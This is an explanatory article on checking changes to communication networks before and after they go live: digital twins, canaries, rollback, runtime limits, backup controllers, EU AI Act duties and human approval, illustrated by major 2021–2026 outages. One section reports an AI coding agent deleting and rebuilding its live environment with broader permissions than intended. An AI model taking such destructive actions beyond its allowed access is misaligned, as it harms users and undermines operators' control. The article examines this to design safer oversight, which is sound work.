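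3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, has a separate specification, which ETSI publishes as *Management aspects of Network Digital Twins* (2026). It includes evaluating high-risk operations as a use case, and states that an operation on the twin should give "a good approximation" of the result on the actual network. An operator can't use this phrase as a pass mark, because whether a 5% error is good enough depends on how close the network is to its limits. 3GPP is also working on a second phase, and its *TR 28.883* (2026) was in draft in February.

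The shortage of numbers partly reflects the state of the research. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) named how much fidelity is enough for a given question as an open problem. In their briefing slides, the Academies state that publicity about digital twins currently outweighs the evidence of their success.

#### The EU AI Act

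The European Union's AI Act is the only item in the table that can impose legal duties by itself. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communication networks.

According to the Act's introductory text, a safety component of such infrastructure directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health, safety and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. One of the text's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

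Under this description, an AI controller that chooses routes or puts cells to sleep to save energy is probably not a safety component, because its purpose is to run the network efficiently. An AI-based gate that protects access to emergency calls is more likely to be one. Oddly, the law could then regulate the gate more strictly than the controller it checks. A gate that only applies fixed rules written by people may not count as an AI system at all.

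Providers of high-risk systems must test them before they enter service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act sets no figure for a network gate, so the provider would have to choose a maximum miss rate and justify it. For critical infrastructure, the provider can normally carry out the required assessment without an outside body.

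These duties apply from August 2026 under the 2024 text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for this category, so operators should check the current timetable.

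## From an approved test to the live network

A gate that passes all its tests will still approve a few faulty changes, so operators add safeguards on the live network. These either monitor real traffic or limit the harm a mistake can cause. Several of the largest outages of 2025 and 2026 hit networks that already had such safeguards, and the operators explained in their reports how the safeguards failed.

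### Running the controller without letting it act

In shadow mode, a controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, but can't send commands. Engineers compare its proposals with what the existing controller or the staff did. This exposes the controller to conditions that a twin may leave out, such as flapping links and missing measurements, without risk to users.

Shadow mode can't show what an action would have caused, because the action never runs. The new controller's decisions also never affect the network conditions it sees later, so a controller whose small errors compound could look sound for weeks and go wrong soon after taking over.

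### A small part of the network first

A canary tests a change on real equipment with real users, so it can reveal chip faults and other problems that no software copy contains. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, releases new software. Each version first handles employees' traffic and then a growing share of customers' traffic, starting with users of the free service. Each service's team decides in advance which measurements indicate failure. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the old version.

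This works only if the rest of the network resembles the canary. Miao and colleagues describe a case in which Tencent's parallel networks, which its engineers call planes, were misleading canaries even though they carry shares of the same traffic. Engineers wanted to take each plane out of service in turn to install updates. They went through a plane's routers one by one, adding a temporary rule that withdrew the route to each.

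The procedure worked on three planes, but on the fourth it lost about 0.2% of packets. Most routers send traffic through preset tunnels, but a configuration error had left one router in the fourth plane using ordinary BGP routes instead. When the engineers withdrew that router's route, the network dropped traffic until the update reached the data centre's router.

Differences like this are common at Tencent because maintenance and mistakes can leave the planes with different configurations for days or months. Traffic between the same two sites can also be dozens of times heavier on one plane than on another, because a very large flow travels on only one plane.

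Tencent now tests changes on emulated copies of all its planes. This should expose a misconfigured router, although Miao and colleagues don't report replaying this failure. The loss happened while the routes were changing, so a test that compared only the settled routes before and after could have missed it.

### How long to wait

A canary also needs enough time for the harm to appear. Microsoft's Azure Front Door directs users to websites and applications through more than 200 locations. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that its changes spread at three speeds:

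| Kind of change | Time to reach the whole network |
|---|---|
| New versions of the service's software | 2–3 weeks |
| Security data, such as attack signatures | More than 12 hours |
| Customers' own settings | 5–10 minutes |

Front Door had two outages in October 2025, and both came from customers' settings. On 29 October, a sequence of changes handled by two versions of the control software produced data that the servers couldn't process properly. The servers loaded the data without trouble, and all health checks passed at every stage. They crashed later, while clearing old data from memory in the background. By then the bad data had spread worldwide. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

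A twin could probably have caught this fault, but only if it ran the real server software until the cleanup finished. A calculation from the settings would have missed it, because the bug was in the program that processed those settings.

Microsoft has since made the servers finish all this work before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show within ten seconds at each stage. The whole release now takes about 45 minutes. The company also planned to add a process called Food Taster, in effect a tiny emulation, to every server by January 2026. Food Taster loads new settings before the live software does and carries no customer traffic, so users won't notice if it crashes.

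Longer waits do little against faults that need a rare condition. Suppose the condition arises at random, once a day on average. The chance that it arises during a release lasting t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/1440)

or about 0.7% for ten minutes and 3% for 45. A 95% chance of seeing it would take three days.

Even months of live use may not reveal a defect. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic. The staged release took several weeks, and the servers then ran for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. On 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The servers should have handled this load, but it triggered a defect in the fix that made them stop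 responding.

Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines, and the defect does more harm on newer machines with more processor cores. An emulated network on small virtual machines would probably have missed it for the same reason, so finding it required a full-load test on the newest hardware.

### Changes that went round the checks

In Front Door's other outage, on 9 October, its protection system blocked some incompatible data from a customer's change. Staff then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, using a procedure that skipped the checks, and the bad data spread beyond the canary sites. Availability fell by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. A twin test would have added nothing, because the protection system had already caught the problem. Tiwari and colleagues report that maintenance work must now go through the same stages and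 health checks as any other change.

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 began when engineers switched off an internal test tool, a change that nobody expected to matter. The company was gradually increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall examines, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the tool couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need the tool at the time, so they disabled it through another system, which reaches every server within seconds.

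This caused 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the engineers followed a standard emergency procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type.

A small emulation could have caught the error with a few ordinary requests, provided it ran the older of Cloudflare's two traffic-handling programs, since the newer one didn't have the bug. But someone would have had to submit the change for testing, and people are least likely to do that when a change looks harmless. Every change should therefore go through a gate, including those that switch off tests or other safeguards.

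Cloudflare had let configuration changes skip gradual release so that it could respond quickly to attackers. After the outages, it concluded that near-instant release is rarely necessary. It has since built Snapstone, a system that it says gives configuration changes gradual release, health monitoring and automatic reversal by default.

Routing changes need the same treatment. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how a change to Cloudflare's management of customer-owned address blocks accidentally withdrew the BGP routes to some of those addresses. Comparing the announced routes before and after the change in the twin would reveal such a mistake, but only if the twin included the address-management software as well as the routers.

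### Undoing a change automatically

Some routers can apply a new configuration for a set time, such as ten minutes, and then restore the old one unless someone confirms the change. If the change locks an engineer out of the router, they can't confirm it, so the router undoes it and they regain access.

The confirmation has to depend on more than access to the router. If an AI agent confirms as soon as it can log in again, the router may keep a filter that has cut off customers. The agent could instead wait until a separate program has checked that important services still work. Neither method helps if the harm appears after the confirmation.

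Other systems, such as the one Cloudflare uses for software releases, reverse a change when measurements get worse. They need a sound version to return to and a quick way to restore it. Azure Front Door had neither on 29 October. It had already saved the bad data as the "last known good" version it would use for recovery, and the crashed servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft aims to cut the reload time to less than ten minutes. It has also changed the servers so that they keep serving traffic with the old settings if the program that loads new ones crashes.

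### Limits while the controller runs

A runtime limit blocks commands outside fixed bounds, whatever the twin predicted. For example, an operator could forbid any controller from shutting down more than two of a site's ten links at once. Such a limit can stop harmful actions that nobody foresaw, and it is simple enough for a person to check. But the program that enforces it can have bugs too.

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that a program audits such commands to prevent mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

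An automatic reaction then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. Communications of the ACM reports that this led to the withdrawal of the BGP routes to the DNS servers. The servers still worked, but the rest of the Internet couldn't reach them.

An emulated backbone would probably have revealed the disconnection if its routers had responded to the command as the real ones did. Outsiders can't be sure, because the exact command and bug remain uncertain and the company declined to add to its published account. A gate might also have let the command through untested, because the command was meant only to measure capacity.

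A limit can even cause an outage if the software handles it badly. Cloudflare uses a learned model to recognise automated visitors. The program that runs the model accepts a file of at most 200 features (the traits the model considers), and the model was using about 60. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, and the file grew past the limit. The program crashed instead of keeping the previous file, and web requests that depended on the program failed. Most traffic took about three hours to recover, according to Cloudflare (2025).

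The system generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced bad ones. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. This pattern could also mislead an automatic reversal system, because a good file, rather than the reversal, might have caused the recovery.

Loading each file into a copy of the real program before release would have caught the fault. A twin containing only routers and links would have missed it because it wouldn't include the program that crashed. Cloudflare is changing its software so that when it receives a bad file, it either returns to a known good state or lets traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through keeps websites available but weakens their protection, so it would be a poor choice for a filter that guards critical equipment.

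### Automation that spreads the damage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses automation to update the DNS records of its database service, DynamoDB. One program, the Planner, writes plans for sharing traffic among servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors emptied an important record on 19 October 2025:

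1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan as part of its normal clean-up, although that plan was now in use.

The record then contained no addresses, so other programs couldn't find the database. The automation couldn't apply any more plans, so people had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB recovered in about three hours, but problems in other services continued until the next afternoon.

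The fault was in the way the Enactors applied the plans, so testing each plan on a twin would not have helped. An emulation of the automation could have reproduced the failure only if it ran at least two Enactors and delayed one for long enough. Engineers would have had to introduce such delays deliberately or use a verifier that tries every order of steps. On the live system, the Enactor could repeat its check when it writes the record, much as the cloud twin Darpan rechecks an action just before running it.

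AWS disabled this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Another automatic safeguard had removed healthy equipment from service during the same outage. Network settings for new servers were arriving late, so some load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, failed their health checks. The removals continued until engineers turned off automatic failover. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

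Automatic redistribution also spread the Microsoft 365 outage. In a hypothetical network, 100 servers each run at 70% of capacity. With 14 out of service, the others run at 81%. If ten of those fail, the rest run at 92%, and if ten more fail, the load reaches 106%. From then on, moving traffic away from failed servers overloads the healthy ones.

At the worst point, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that a separate mechanism that should have contained the outage also failed. Microsoft plans to divide the gateways into smaller zones so an overload in one zone can't spread to all the others.

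### A simpler controller in reserve

Another safeguard is a second controller that takes over when the first behaves dangerously. Belter and Głąbowski trace this idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one designed for safety. In a wide-area network, a learned model might choose paths in normal conditions, and the backup would use a fixed set that engineers have already checked. The backup can waste capacity as long as it keeps the network working.

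The system has to switch to the backup early enough for it to act. Suppose the load on a link is rising by one percentage point a second, and the backup takes eight seconds to move traffic elsewhere. The backup must take over before the load reaches 92%. If the system waits until packets are lost, the link will stay overloaded for at least eight seconds.

A backup may also share the main system's faults. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic-handling software, which had the same problem with smaller effects. The backup also needs enough capacity to take on extra work at a bad moment. Microsoft 365 has two independent gateway systems so that one can replace the other. Teams traffic that had arrived through a routine switch between them helped overload the gateways in 2026.

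After its 2025 outages, Microsoft gave some of its own critical services a separate set of Front Door servers that run on day-old configurations. This gives Microsoft a day to notice a bad change before it reaches those servers. But urgent changes, such as a block on a new attack, are also delayed unless engineers can send them by another route.

### An outage attributed to an AI agent

In December 2025, an AWS system in mainland China was down for 13 hours. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) cites unnamed employees who told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. The Decoder reports that the outage affected cost-management features and that Amazon rejects the employees' account, blaming misconfigured access controls.

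The two explanations are compatible, because Kiro could have made a bad decision that the access controls should have stopped. It normally needed approval from two people, but it had reportedly inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it broader access than intended.

The system was a cloud service, not a communication network, but the lesson for a gate is similar. A test on a copy would almost certainly have shown the service disappearing when the agent deleted its environment, but the test would have been useless if the agent could act without passing it. An operator can prevent this by denying the agent permission to change the live network and letting only the gate send commands.

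After a series of outages in November 2026, some people, including the US homeland security secretary, suspected that AI was to blame. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the companies and agencies involved named other causes, such as software bugs and surges in traffic. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage. Americans filed nearly six million problem reports in seven days, the most in a year, but there were three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

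AI could still have contributed indirectly. Walker notes that AI has greatly sped up software writing and may overwhelm the people who review the code. An incident report that attributes an outage to an ordinary bug might not show whether AI contributed in this way.

### What operators let AI do

Deutsche Telekom is extending AI agents from its radio network to the rest of its network, but it intends to keep human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*).

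The Indonesian operator Indosat and its supplier Huawei give the twin a larger role, according to the companies' own account in *Trusted Autonomous Intervention* (Baldock, 2026). Their system predicts faults and lets AI agents act on them, while limiting each agent's permissions and recording every action. Before a high-risk action, a twin should simulate the action's purpose, its effects and whether engineers could reverse it.

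The companies say the system is live at more than 55,000 sites. They report 55% fewer incidents and a 15% shorter average repair time, but they give no comparison network that would separate the twin's effect from that of better fault prediction. They describe allowing only validated actions to proceed as their "intent", so it is unclear whether the twin already checks every high-risk action.

The table separates systems in daily use from those that researchers have only demonstrated:

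| Operator or system | Who or what proposes the change | Main check before it takes effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Engineers, for new controller settings | Emulation, then a limited live trial | In use |
| ByteDance | Engineers | Emulation, mandatory for critical changes | In use |
| Alibaba | Engineers | Formal verification | In use |
| Deutsche Telekom | AI agents | Human approval for critical changes | Expanding |
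| Indosat and Huawei | AI agents | Simulation in a twin for high-risk actions | In use; extent of twin checks unclear |
| Aether | Engineers or other software | Tests by AI agents, then a human decision | Tested on two reconstructed incidents |
| OpenTwin | xApps | Automatic gate | Tested in simulation and on laboratory radios |

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have published the most detailed results from live networks, but the changes they test are proposed by people. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well a twin restrains an AI controller that acts on its own.

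### The dispute over human approval

Supporters of human approval argue that a person may know something the twin leaves out, such as a concert that evening or a hospital that depends on one link. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Axios that organisations are removing cross-checks and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. The reports about Kiro support this view. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee said engineers had let AI agents resolve problems without intervention, and the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". A reviewer who saw a plan to delete a live environment would have had a good chance of stopping it.

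Critics reply that approval causes delay and soon becomes routine. People can also make mistakes, as in the Front Door outage, when staff bypassed a correct refusal. Delaying a repair also does harm. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its security controls had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. No person can review an xApp's commands one by one when the xApp has less than a second to act.

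None of these operators has published how often human reviewers reject a faulty change that a twin has passed, so both sides rely mainly on individual cases. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. The gate in the earlier example approved 451 changes, of which three were faulty. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 75 hours:

| Share of remaining faults that the reviewer catches | Faults caught on average | Hours of review per fault caught |
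|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 250 |

Fifty hours of work may be too much to prevent a short outage at one branch office, but it is worthwhile to prevent one that affects a million people. It therefore makes sense to review only critical changes, as Deutsche Telekom intends. Reviewers would also have more time for each decision. This matters because faults are so rare here that a reviewer would have about an even chance of seeing none in the first 100 changes, and could easily stop reading closely after that many sound ones.

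For actions too fast to review, people can approve limits in advance and examine a sample of the results. For slower changes, the reviewer needs to see which tests passed and what the twin left out. The operator can also plant a few requests with known faults, which are blocked from the live network even if the reviewer approves them. The share the reviewer catches would show whether they are checking requests or approving them routinely.
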